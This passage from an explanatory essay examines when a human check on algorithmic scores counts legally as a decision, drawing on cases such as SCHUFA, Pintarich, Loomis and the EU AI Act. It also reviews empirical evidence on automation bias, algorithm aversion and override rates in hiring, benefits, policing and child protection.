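It is less clear how far the ruling reaches beyond credit. The CJEU stressed that three parties were involved, and it relied partly on the fact that the bank lacked the information OQ wanted. When the agency that handles Denise's rent supplement produces its own preliminary assessment, it already has that kind of information. But it could still have an officer simply sign whatever the system produces, and the concern about evasion would then apply as it did to the bank.

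A Dutch court had faced a version of this problem with SyRI, a government system that linked personal data to detect possible welfare fraud. Campaigners argued that submitting a risk report about someone was an automated decision. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025), the court agreed that such a report significantly affected the person, although it had no legal effect. The court did not rule on whether the report met the definition in Article 22, but it considered this effect when deciding whether the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. After SCHUFA, a court might ask more narrowly whether a fraud flag determines who gets investigated. It does if investigators visit nearly everyone on the list, even though the flag may not determine who loses a benefit.

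### The tax office's letter

The CJEU considered the score's effect on OQ, whereas the Federal Court of Australia considered an official's mental process in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018).

Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office A$1,156,787.72, including about A$821,000 in tax and A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to waive the interest. An officer spoke to both men, typed some details into a template for bulk letters and had the letter sent without reading it. The letter, dated 8 December 2014, stated that the office would accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43 by 30 January and called this a "payout figure" that included interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The sum was about A$318,000 less than the total on his account, and the office later demanded most of the interest.

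Pintarich argued that the letter had already waived the interest, which would have left the office nothing to decide. All three appeal judges agreed that the letter naturally read that way, but two ruled against him. They held that a decision to waive interest requires both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward expression of that conclusion. The officer had reached no conclusion about the interest. He wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to waive so much, and he could not explain how the sentence about it had got into the letter. In October 2018, the High Court refused to hear a further appeal because the appeal had insufficient prospects of success (The Tax Institute, 2018).

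Justice Kerr dissented. In his view, an official with the necessary authority makes a decision when, in the agency's ordinary work, they do something that outsiders would understand as a decision. He compared the case to an official who dictates a letter, gets back a garbled version and signs it without checking. The official has still made a decision, though not the intended one, and he thought the same applied to a letter produced from a computer template. Otherwise, agencies could disown their letters by citing their staff's private thoughts. He also observed that machines now make many decisions without any human mental process, and that the legal idea of a decision must change to reflect this.

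The majority's rule prevents a clerical slip from giving away A$318,000 without anyone having decided to. But the loss then falls on a person who had no way to spot the slip, and possibly on the bank that lent him the money. The majority expected such cases to be rare. Kerr doubted this, and his argument was the stronger one even before officials could use language models to draft their letters.

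No computer assessed Pintarich's request, so the case did not directly test a machine's decision. But if the majority's test were applied literally to a fully automated refusal, nobody would have decided the claim because nobody thought about it, and the claimant might have no decision to challenge in court. Australian statutes can avoid this by treating the computer's output as an official's decision, as social security law does. If an agency automates a step without such a provision, the lack of human thought could shield the result from review.

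### A risk score at sentencing

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) takes a third approach, allowing a score to be used as long as it doesn't determine the outcome. Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two less serious charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses the defendant's criminal file and an interview to rate the risk of reoffending from one to ten. Loomis was rated high risk on all three of its scales.

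The trial judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". The judge then ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk assessment tools. His two sentences totaled six years in prison and five under supervision.

Loomis argued that he could not check the accuracy of a secret formula, that a score based on groups denied him an individual sentence, and that the tool should not have taken his sex into account. The Supreme Court rejected these arguments but restricted how judges may use the tool. They may not use a score to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. They may consider the score when deciding whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision, but it may not be the deciding factor. They must also explain which other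 factors independently support the sentence.

In addition, any sentencing report with COMPAS scores must carry written warnings that:

- the company has kept its method of weighing factors secret;
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not individuals;
- some studies have raised the question of whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high risk;
- nobody has yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population;
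- its developers intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole.

These restrictions are hard to apply because whether a defendant can live safely in the community and whether he should go to prison are often the same question. By ruling out probation for Loomis, the trial judge sent him to prison. In *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately to insist that judges may "consider" the score but not "rely" on it, though it would be difficult to tell which a judge had done. In ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, the law professor Christopher Slobogin objected that, other things being equal, a high score makes a defendant much less likely to get the minimum sentence or avoid prison.

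The evidence that the score had not determined the sentence was also thin. After Loomis challenged the sentence, the trial judge said that it "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS, which had merely corroborated the other findings. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this and concluded that the score had received little or no weight. The judge may well have been right, given the other reasons for the sentence. But people are poor at judging what influenced them, and the score was weak corroboration because COMPAS had calculated it partly from the same criminal record.

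In SCHUFA, by contrast, the judges had a finding about what banks usually did with low scores. Wisconsin could look for similar evidence by comparing the sentences of defendants who have similar records but different scores. Its corrections department expects staff to disagree with COMPAS in about 10 per cent of cases. If a court's sentences never departed from the scores, its claim that the scores were only one factor would need closer examination.

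### A thousand job applications

OQ, Pintarich and Loomis each dealt with one score or letter. Many processes have several stages, and people who drop out early may get very different treatment from those who reach the end.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for five jobs, and 100 of them are strong candidates. Software scores the applications and rejects the lowest 800. A recruiter then carefully reads the other 200 and hires five people.

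| Stage | Applicants | Strong candidates among them |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 1,000 | 100 |
| Rejected by the software | 800 | 30 |
| Rejected by the recruiter | 195 | 65 |
| Hired | 5 | 5 |

The employer can truthfully say that a person chose everyone it hired, but software alone made 800 of the 995 rejections, or 80 per cent. The 30 strong candidates the software removed have no chance, however good the recruiter is.

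*Is That Your Final Decision?* (Binns and Veale, 2021) identifies five complications in applying Article 22 to such processes. Human involvement may look adequate for the process as a whole even though some people, here the 800, get none. It is also unclear whether the decision is made when the software calculates the score, when it applies the cut-off, or when the employer fills the jobs. SCHUFA has since strengthened the case for looking at the score.

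The third complication is whether the effect on the applicant has to materialise or only be possible. The software could have rejected any of the 1,000 applicants, but it rejected only 800. Article 22 protects all 1,000 if a potential effect is enough, but only the 800 if the effect has to materialise. In the second case, the employer cannot know in advance whom Article 22 will protect. That matters if the employer wants to rely on explicit consent, because it would have to obtain consent before the software runs.

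If the recruiter read all 1,000 applications and chose at random among the strong candidates, each strong candidate would have a 5 per cent chance of a job. Losing that chance once may not seem very significant, but the loss matters more if most employers in the area use the same software, because the same people will lose out each time. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of what Article 22 covers, so an employer would struggle to argue that the loss is trivial.

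Binns and Veale's last two complications concern the steps before the final decision. An early automated stage can rule out later outcomes even if a person is involved further on, as with the 30 strong candidates. And a legal test that concentrates on the final decision can distract from the importance of the steps before it. In a review of the article for Jotwell (2022), Hildebrandt suggests that this last problem may be the most significant, because earlier automated steps shape the options available to the person who decides. For instance, an insurer's software might estimate how much a customer is willing to pay, and an employee who sees that estimate might then set the premium. Binns and Veale doubted that courts or regulators could find clear, fair and consistent interpretations for many real processes.

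Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, has tried to answer this question for hiring in *Meaningful human involvement*, which presents its findings on automated recruitment. In one example, software marks each candidate red, amber or green but rejects nobody. The hiring manager is trained to review every score, but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO regards these rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button each time. A green candidate in the same hiring round may still get a human decision.

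Managers do this because it saves time. Reading 1,000 applications at five minutes each takes about 83 hours. If 800 of them are red and the manager spends ten seconds on each of those, the red ones take a little over two hours and the other 200 take about 17. That saving is most of the reason for buying the software. Nobody can weigh an application in ten seconds, so an employer can often discover the problem from its own records.

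Most of the employers the ICO dealt with believed their tools only supported decisions, but the evidence it saw indicated that they were using them to make solely automated ones. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37 per cent of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel staff reported automating rejections entirely. The ICO describes a tension between efficiency and meaningful human involvement in each decision, about each candidate and at each stage. Employers can resolve it by having someone properly consider every candidate or by accepting that the decisions are automated and applying the legal safeguards.

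The recruiter could improve the process by reading a random sample of the rejected applications. Reading 80 of the 800 would take less than seven hours and should turn up about three strong candidates. The employer would then learn that its filter was probably discarding around 30, and could lower the cut-off. But no human would have decided on the other 720 applications, so the sample would not change the legal status of those rejections.

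### Four legal thresholds

Legislators have set different boundaries between assisting a decision and making one. In the table, a score "counts" if it triggers the law's duties even though a person makes the final decision.

| Law | Threshold | When does a score count? | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Article 22 | Decision based "solely" on automated processing | When the final decision draws strongly on it, at least in cases like SCHUFA | Prohibited, with three exceptions |
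| UK: UK GDPR, Article 22A | "No meaningful human involvement" in taking the decision | When the person's part is not meaningful | Generally allowed with safeguards |
| California: privacy regulations on automated decision-making technology | Technology used to "replace or substantially replace" human decision-making | When the business uses the output without human involvement as the regulations define it | Notice, access and, in many cases, an opt-out |
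| Australia: Privacy Principle 1.7 | A program makes the decision or does something "substantially and directly related" to making it | When its contribution is substantial and direct | Description in the privacy policy |

Britain's version has applied since 5 February 2026, when the old restrictions were removed, according to Brightmine's *Shortlisting*. The ICO says the new wording confirms its existing guidance that a token human gesture doesn't count. The practical change is that an employer that provides the safeguards may now let software reject the 800. British courts are also not bound by SCHUFA, which was decided after Brexit. They could ask how meaningful a part the person taking the final decision played, without treating the score as a separate decision.

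California's regulations define "substantially replace" as using the output to make a decision without human involvement. This is narrower than the phrase suggests, since a dominant score is not enough by itself. The human involvement must meet certain conditions, including the authority to change the decision. This test is close to the British one. It would cover the 800 applicants whom the software rejected, but not the 195 whose applications the recruiter analysed and had the power to accept.

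The Australian principle, which takes effect on 10 December 2026, could cover all 995 rejections. It applies if the program uses personal information and the decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect someone's rights or interests. A score that the recruiter weighs heavily may be substantially and directly related to the decision even if the recruiter also reads the CV. The same would be true of the proposal to pay Denise A$124, but a program that only stored her form probably would not qualify.

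Australia has the widest of these thresholds but the lightest duty. An Australian organisation only has to describe its use of such programs in its privacy policy, whereas an EU organisation whose system meets the Article 22 test may have to stop using it. This trade-off is sensible, because a ban as wide as the Australian definition would catch much of the ordinary software that helps officials do their jobs, while a disclosure rule limited to solely automated decisions would miss most of the systems that influence outcomes. The Australian wording also fits poorly with the majority's test in Pintarich, because it treats a computer program as able to make a decision, while the test requires a mental process.

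### Preparatory tasks under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act instead classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended for certain sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and eligibility for public benefits, regardless of whether the system or a person makes the final decision. A system that filters job applications is high-risk even if a recruiter reads every one.

Article 6(3) provides a way out for systems that pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, including because they do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The system must also fit at least one of four descriptions:

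- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate applications.
- It improves the result of work a person has already finished, for example by polishing the language of a letter.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment, such as indexing or translating documents.

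The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, which always count as high-risk if they have one of the listed uses. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as health, finances, reliability or performance at work. Software that files Denise's hospital letter under "medical evidence" could therefore qualify for the exemption, but a model that uses the letter and her work history to predict whether she has special circumstances almost certainly could not. The score in the hiring example almost certainly wouldn't qualify either, even if the employer calls it preparatory.

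The company that provides the system classifies it and must document its reasons, so it has an incentive to describe a score as preparation. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, are supposed to make classification more uniform. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect. According to Bauer's *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), the draft makes clear that a system remains high-risk even with a person added, if that person cannot in fact overturn its output. Consultation on the draft closed on 23 July, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded gave the end of 2026 as the target for a final version. Bauer notes that the duties for the listed uses have been postponed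 to 2 December 2027.

Simple programs can fall outside the AI Act because its definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. In 2022, while the Act was still a proposal, Hildebrandt warned that such a definition would leave a gap in protection. That gap could be large. A European agency that calculated debts by averaging annual income, as Robodebt did, would probably not be using AI under the Act, though Article 22 of the GDPR could still apply to the debts.

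The two laws can also lead to different conclusions about a system they both cover. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that, after SCHUFA, an organisation can meet the Act's requirements for human oversight and still make an automated decision under Article 22. If an employer trains its recruiters and gives them full authority to override the scores, but they never open the files of the 800 lowest-ranked applicants, those rejections are still solely automated.

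## Do people correct a machine's recommendations?

Recruiters who never open the low-ranked files cannot correct their scores. Those who do open them can still go wrong. They may accept a bad score even though the CV contradicts it, which psychologists call automation bias. They may reject a good score because they distrust software or overrate their own judgement, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Or they may follow the score for some applicants and not for others, depending on who the applicant is. Fixing one of these failures can worsen another. Staff who become more suspicious of the software will catch more of its errors, but they will probably also overturn more of its correct scores.

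### How checking can add errors

Suppose a system recommends granting or refusing each of 1,000 benefit claims and gets 10 per cent of them wrong. An officer checks every recommendation. She corrects 30 per cent of the wrong ones but overturns 5 per cent of the right ones.

| | Recommendations | Overrides | Wrong after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| Right recommendations | 900 | 45 | 45 |
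| Total | 1,000 | 75 | 115 |

The officer's overrides raise the error rate from 10 to 11.5 per cent. She has some skill, since she is six times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. But right recommendations outnumber wrong ones by nine to one, so she introduces more errors than she corrects.

Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong recommendations that the checker corrects, and *s* the share of right recommendations that the checker changes to wrong ones. The error rate after the check is *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*s*. The check reduces the error rate only if *ec* > (1 − *e*)*s*, or equivalently *c*/*s* > (1 − *e*)/*e*.

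When the machine's error rate, *e*, is 10 per cent, a checker improves the results only if she is more than nine times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. If the officer still spoils 5 per cent of the right answers, she must correct more than 45 per cent of the wrong ones. At her current rates, she would improve a system that erred in more than about 14 per cent of cases. If the system erred in only 2 per cent, the ratio of her correction rate to her spoiling rate would have to exceed 49. Someone who overrides at random corrects and spoils at the same rate, and so does harm unless the machine is wrong more than half the time.

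When there are only two possible outcomes, checking reduces errors if more than half of the overrides are right. In the example, 30 of the 75 overrides are right, so checking increases errors.

A count of errors gives them all equal weight, but they are rarely equally bad. If the 30 corrections saved tenants from eviction and the 45 new errors each cost the agency $124, most people would accept the trade. An agency that defends its human check on these grounds should be able to say which errors its staff catch.

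### Accuracy in the laboratory

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95 per cent of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the machine's output. The paper measured performance with Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual results.

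On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.23). The loss was slightly larger in tasks where people chose between set options (*g* = −0.27), which is what most administrative decisions involve. The combination did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (*g* = −0.54).

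Two tasks from a single set of experiments show the difference. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time in each.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In the bird task, the machine alone got 27 per cent of answers wrong and people using it got 10 per cent wrong, so they must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 machine errors. In the hotel review task, where people alone did little better than chance, they changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine.

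Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same team, repeats the review for generative AI, such as language models, with almost entirely new studies. By 26 October 2026 it covered 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) and worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35), though only 171 comparisons included a test of the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong. But the results agree with those of the earlier, conventional review, so such mistakes are unlikely to have produced the main result.

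Based on these averages, an agency whose officers now decide alone can expect a good tool to help them. But if the tool already outperforms the officers, the agency can't expect their checks to improve accuracy, and the checks may well reduce it. More agencies will be in this second position as models improve.

Average accuracy also doesn't show which kind of error caused the loss. In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the proportion of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25 per cent. In 560 assessments with AI support, they switched from their initial judgement to the AI's contrary one 67 times. The switch corrected a mistake 29 times and replaced a right answer with a wrong one 38 times, or in about 7 per cent of all assessments. The difference between the two counts could easily be due to chance. Time pressure did not change how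 often wrong advice misled the experts, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

Other people are more prone to reject a machine's good advice than to accept its bad advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the American public with cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. It found automation bias (accepting bad advice) in 9.0 per cent of the public and 3.9 per cent of the cadets, and algorithm aversion (rejecting good advice) in 45.1 and 44.4 per cent. Algorithm aversion deserves at least as much attention as automation bias, because an accurate machine gives good advice far more often than bad.

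Expertise doesn't reliably protect people from bad advice. In *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their level of experience. *What's the Difference?* (2026) cites similar evidence that wrong advice from language models can sway medically trained users who know the technology well.

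Whether people correct a machine also depends on how much effort it takes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions marked as coming from AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. Many offices also make it more work to correct a recommendation than to accept it. If staff can accept one with a click but must justify an override in writing, they have a reason to accept it that has nothing to do with the case.

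### Following advice about some people and not others

Two large experiments on hiring and lending tested whether people correct for bias in a machine's recommendations. Neither found that they do, although the participants behaved very differently.

For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned money according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

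One group of 460 people had no AI. A second group of 474 got advice from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality. A third group of 477 got advice from a "generic" system that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals chose the recommended applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance, even when the system graded one applicant clearly above the other. Most of them would have earned more by always following the advice, and they earned no more with AI than without it. This is algorithm aversion, yet the advice still changed whom they chose. Professionals without AI somewhat favoured women, those with the fair system favoured neither sex, and those with the generic system favoured men. The professionals followed the generic system as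 readily as the fair one, despite the warning.

Participants who said they preferred one gender or nationality also tended to choose accordingly, to about the same degree with either system or with none. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's policy research team, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports that conclusion, although it paid people for picking high performers and did not penalise them for discriminating, whereas a real employer faces lawsuits. Follow-up interviews with 13 participants also support it, since they saw their role as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines.

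Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, got much stronger obedience at the University of Washington. They recruited 575 people online to screen CVs for 16 occupations, and 528 of them supplied usable data. Each screen showed five candidates: two white, two from one other racial group, all four about equally qualified, and one unqualified. Participants had four minutes to choose three, so anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to favour one group. The recommendations were simulated, and the researchers took the moderate level of bias from tests of real language models. These are their estimates for high-status jobs:

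| Recommendation | Share of recommendations favouring white candidates | Participants favouring white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9% |

Participants showed no racial preference for these jobs without biased advice, but when they received it, their choices matched the bias in the machine's recommendations almost exactly. They resisted only slightly when the bias was total. Even participants who called the recommendations poor shifted their choices substantially towards them when the severe bias favoured non-white candidates. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations beforehand seemed to move choices by about 13 per cent against the stereotype, but none of the individual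 comparisons was statistically significant.

The candidates' equal qualifications probably explain much of the difference between the two experiments. When four candidates are equally good, it is reasonable to break the tie by following a recommendation, and no single CV shows that the advice is wrong. The professionals in Italy and Germany, by contrast, had visible differences to weigh and money at stake. Applicants still have reason to worry, because shortlists involve many close calls, and a small bias in each can exclude a group without anyone making an obvious mistake.

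### What an override rate can show

Agencies rarely run experiments on their own staff, but they can count how often staff override a recommendation, and critics often cite a low count as proof that human review is a formality. A prominent example is VioGén, a tool used by the Spanish police. Officers ask a woman who reports domestic violence questions, and software turns her answers into a risk level that determines her protection. Police discreetly check on her from time to time at the lowest levels and give her an alarm button at the highest.

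Spanish police officers can manually raise the risk level that VioGén assigns. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, a 2014 study found that they kept the automatic result in 95 per cent of cases. Eticas Foundation's *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* concludes from this that the system, rather than the police, determines what protection each woman gets.

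The figure does not prove that. In the following example, officers at each of three agencies override 50 of 1,000 results and keep the other 95 per cent.

| | Machine's errors | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Errors after the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate tool, skilled checkers | 50 | 45 | 5 | 10 |
| Inaccurate tool, same overrides | 300 | 45 | 5 | 260 |
| Accurate tool, unskilled checkers | 50 | 3 | 47 | 94 |

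An override rate of 5 per cent is consistent with checking that is excellent, useless or harmful. But officers who override 5 per cent of results cannot have corrected errors in more than 5 per cent of cases. If independent evidence showed that VioGén underrated the danger in 20 per cent of cases, officers would have left at least three-quarters of those errors uncorrected.

Spain has published little of the evidence needed to tell these possibilities apart. *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times investigation carried by The Star, reports that the government had released no comprehensive data on the system's effectiveness and had refused an outside audit. The override figure is also old, and *Spain overhauls ‘VioGén’ programme used to identify potential victims of domestic violence* (2025), published by Spain in English, reports that the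 government has since announced significant changes.

Needlessly raising a woman's risk rating uses police time, but failing to raise one that is too low can lead to her death. Officers could therefore raise many correct ratings for each error they fixed and still do good overall, so a 5 per cent override rate may be too low even if the software is fairly accurate.

A low correction rate can also mean that staff are not free to disagree. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. Much of the data came from a computer-based interview. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, notes that the interview question about a person's main obstacle to finding work looked open-ended but had 22 fixed answers. The software put 2 per cent of people in the first profile, 65 per cent in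 the second and 33 per cent in the third. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that profiling shut many people out of employment programmes and left them no right of appeal.

Advisers were formally allowed to change a profile, but the EDPS lists several obstacles: heavy workloads, too little training, no clear guidance on when to override, and results that were hard to compare with the person's actual situation. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. Where overrides were banned, their absence is not evidence about the software's accuracy or the advisers' judgement.

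Even a high override rate doesn't by itself show that staff are correcting the machine's mistakes. Wisconsin's corrections department expects staff to disagree with COMPAS in 10 per cent of cases, but they could reach that rate by picking cases at random. To learn whether checking works, an agency has to re-examine a sample of accepted and overridden cases, preferably using reviewers who don't know what the machine recommended.

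### Judges and child-protection screeners

Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021) reviews studies of judges in several American jurisdictions. They often overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants before trial, so more people stayed in jail than if the judges had followed the recommendations. The judges also tended to be harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same risk score.

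*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) summarises a study of bail in Kentucky. The racial gap in detention grew after the state introduced risk scores, both because judges in whiter counties followed the scores more often and because judges overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black.

An overall override rate would not reveal racial differences in how judges depart from recommendations. Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 white defendants all get a low score and a recommendation of release, and judges override it for 160 of the Black defendants and 80 of the white ones. The overall override rate is 12 per cent, and an audit of the scores would find identical treatment, yet twice as many Black defendants as white ones go to jail. Testing the software alone is therefore not enough, though the gap does not by itself prove prejudice,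 since judges may know relevant facts that the score leaves out.

Judges also catch some errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe research in Maryland, where human mistakes had produced wrong sentencing recommendations. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but for violent offences they were more likely to follow those that were mistakenly too low.

The best field evidence that staff can correct a machine comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Its child-protection hotline uses a tool that scores each call from 1 to 20, based on how likely the children are to be removed from home or reported again. Screeners then decide whether to send someone to investigate. If the score for risk of removal is 18 or more, the software marks the case for mandatory investigation, and a screener needs a supervisor's approval to drop it.

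After the tool launched in August 2016, a fault set some of its inputs to zero, so some screeners saw wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated what the scores should have been. Their data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the launch and showed real decisions made with faulty advice, which nobody could ethically have arranged as an experiment.

The screeners took the tool into account, since their decisions matched the risk scores more closely after its launch than before, but they didn't follow it blindly. When the score shown was between 11 and 15, they sent about 30 per cent of families for investigation if the score was right or too high, and almost 60 per cent if it was too low. Investigators offered services to more than half of the families they visited whose scores had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others in that range. The screeners seem to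 have found families who needed help.

They did less well with scores that were too high. They sent for investigation 66 per cent of all cases that the software marked as mandatory, and 57 per cent of those it had marked by mistake. The researchers found no sign that willingness to follow the tool widened racial gaps or varied with neighbourhood poverty, unlike in Kentucky.

Three conditions made this possible. Screeners heard the call, which the tool did not take into account. They could open the county's records and see the correct history even where the tool had counted zero. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether later recruits would do as well, a question that is more pressing now that agencies have used such tools for a decade.

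The fault was also an unusually favourable test of whether people correct a machine, because the screeners had the facts that the software had lost. An error in the model itself, such as too much weight on past contact with public services, would be much harder to notice because the records would be consistent with the score.

### Green's case against relying on human checks

Green surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that people can't reliably do what these policies ask of them, and that the policies still make it easier to adopt bad systems.

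His first argument rests on evidence like that above, and on a problem the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. Organisations install automation because it does a job better than people, then ask the same people to check that it is doing the job well. By the earlier calculation, the better the machine, the more discerning the checker must be, but buying a better machine does not make the staff more discerning.

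Green's second argument is about politics. If officials worry that a tool is inaccurate or unfair, promising a human check calms them without fixing the tool. Green applies this to the Loomis case, in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court answered doubts about COMPAS by relying on the judge's discretion. He argues that there is no reason to use the score if it can't change the sentence, and that the doubts about its accuracy remain if it can. An experiment described in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) gives this some support. Adding a human made people more willing to use automated decisions but made the decisions less accurate. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) make the same complaint about companies that now advertise a "human in the loop" without saying what the human does.

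Human oversight also shifts blame onto the people overseeing the system, according to Green. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". The department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, and he and the suppliers, not the detective, were responsible for its use.

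The detective did work badly, and a fair account would blame both. But with 96 per cent of matches wrong, even a good investigator could have achieved little. Given 100 matches, an investigator who caught 90 per cent of the wrong ones and kept all four right ones would be left with about 14 suspects, of whom roughly 10 would be innocent.

Green acknowledges the Allegheny County case, which is the strongest evidence against his first argument. It shows that his claim is too broad if it means that people cannot correct algorithms at all. Overall accuracy is also the wrong measure of a checker who has information the machine lacks. An officer may be worse than the software at predicting who will find work, but still be the only one who knows that a claimant started chemotherapy last week. The Allegheny screeners had this kind of information, unlike the people judging hotel reviews.

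The political argument holds despite this reply. A county that can show its screeners catch errors has a good reason to keep them, but most agencies that cite a human check have never tested it. Green wants agencies to produce evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before they adopt the tool, and to get public approval. He doesn't propose removing people from decisions. His demand is reasonable, since testing is far less of a burden than dealing with a scandal, though a small agency may struggle to do it.

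### Designs that improve the check

Green accepts that better design could help, and the most promising method is to ask people to decide before they see the machine's answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that this reduces over-reliance. In Denise's case, the officer would write down whether her hospital stay counts as special circumstances before seeing the recommendation. If the two agreed, the officer could close the file. If they differed, the officer would have a reason of her own to compare with the machine's. This doesn't eliminate over-reliance, since the pathology experts had also made their own estimates and still gave up 38 right answers. It also takes longer, because the officer has to do the work that the recommendation was supposed to save.

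The evidence is mixed on whether people decide better when a machine explains its recommendations. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with advice from software. They chose less accurately when the advice was wrong and came with a limited but easily understood explanation. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations in their 2024 review, but in their 2026 update, people gained more from AI that gave explanations. These results can be consistent if explanations mostly make people more likely to follow advice, which helps when the advice is right and hurts when it is wrong.

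An explanation is more useful if it makes the advice easy to check. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when verifying an answer is easy compared with working it out alone. A paragraph on why Denise qualifies for $124 encourages the officer to agree, but with a link from the $840 to the payroll entry, she can see in seconds whether the entry belongs to the right Denise and covers a normal fortnight.

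Agencies can also divide the work between software and people instead of having a person repeat all of it. In the 2026 update, people and AI did better when they handled different parts of a task than in other combinations, but the studies differed in so many ways that the division of labour may not be the reason. In Denise's case, the software would do the arithmetic, and an officer would judge her reason for being late without a recommendation from the software.

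None of this works if staff lack the time or freedom to disagree with the machine, as in Poland, and the law also sets requirements for the person who does the checking. Some agencies have instead removed the override, as Australia did with its aged care assessment tool. In the example at the start, removing the override would bring the error rate back down from 11.5 to 10 per cent, but the 30 people whose cases the officer had corrected would then get the wrong decision.

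## What do the rules ask of the person who checks the machine?

The child-protection screeners in Allegheny County had the information and freedom to correct their tool, while Polish job advisers often lacked both. Regulators in Britain, the EU and California have now tried to write this distinction into their rules. English courts could address some of the same issues using a 1976 judgment about grammar schools.

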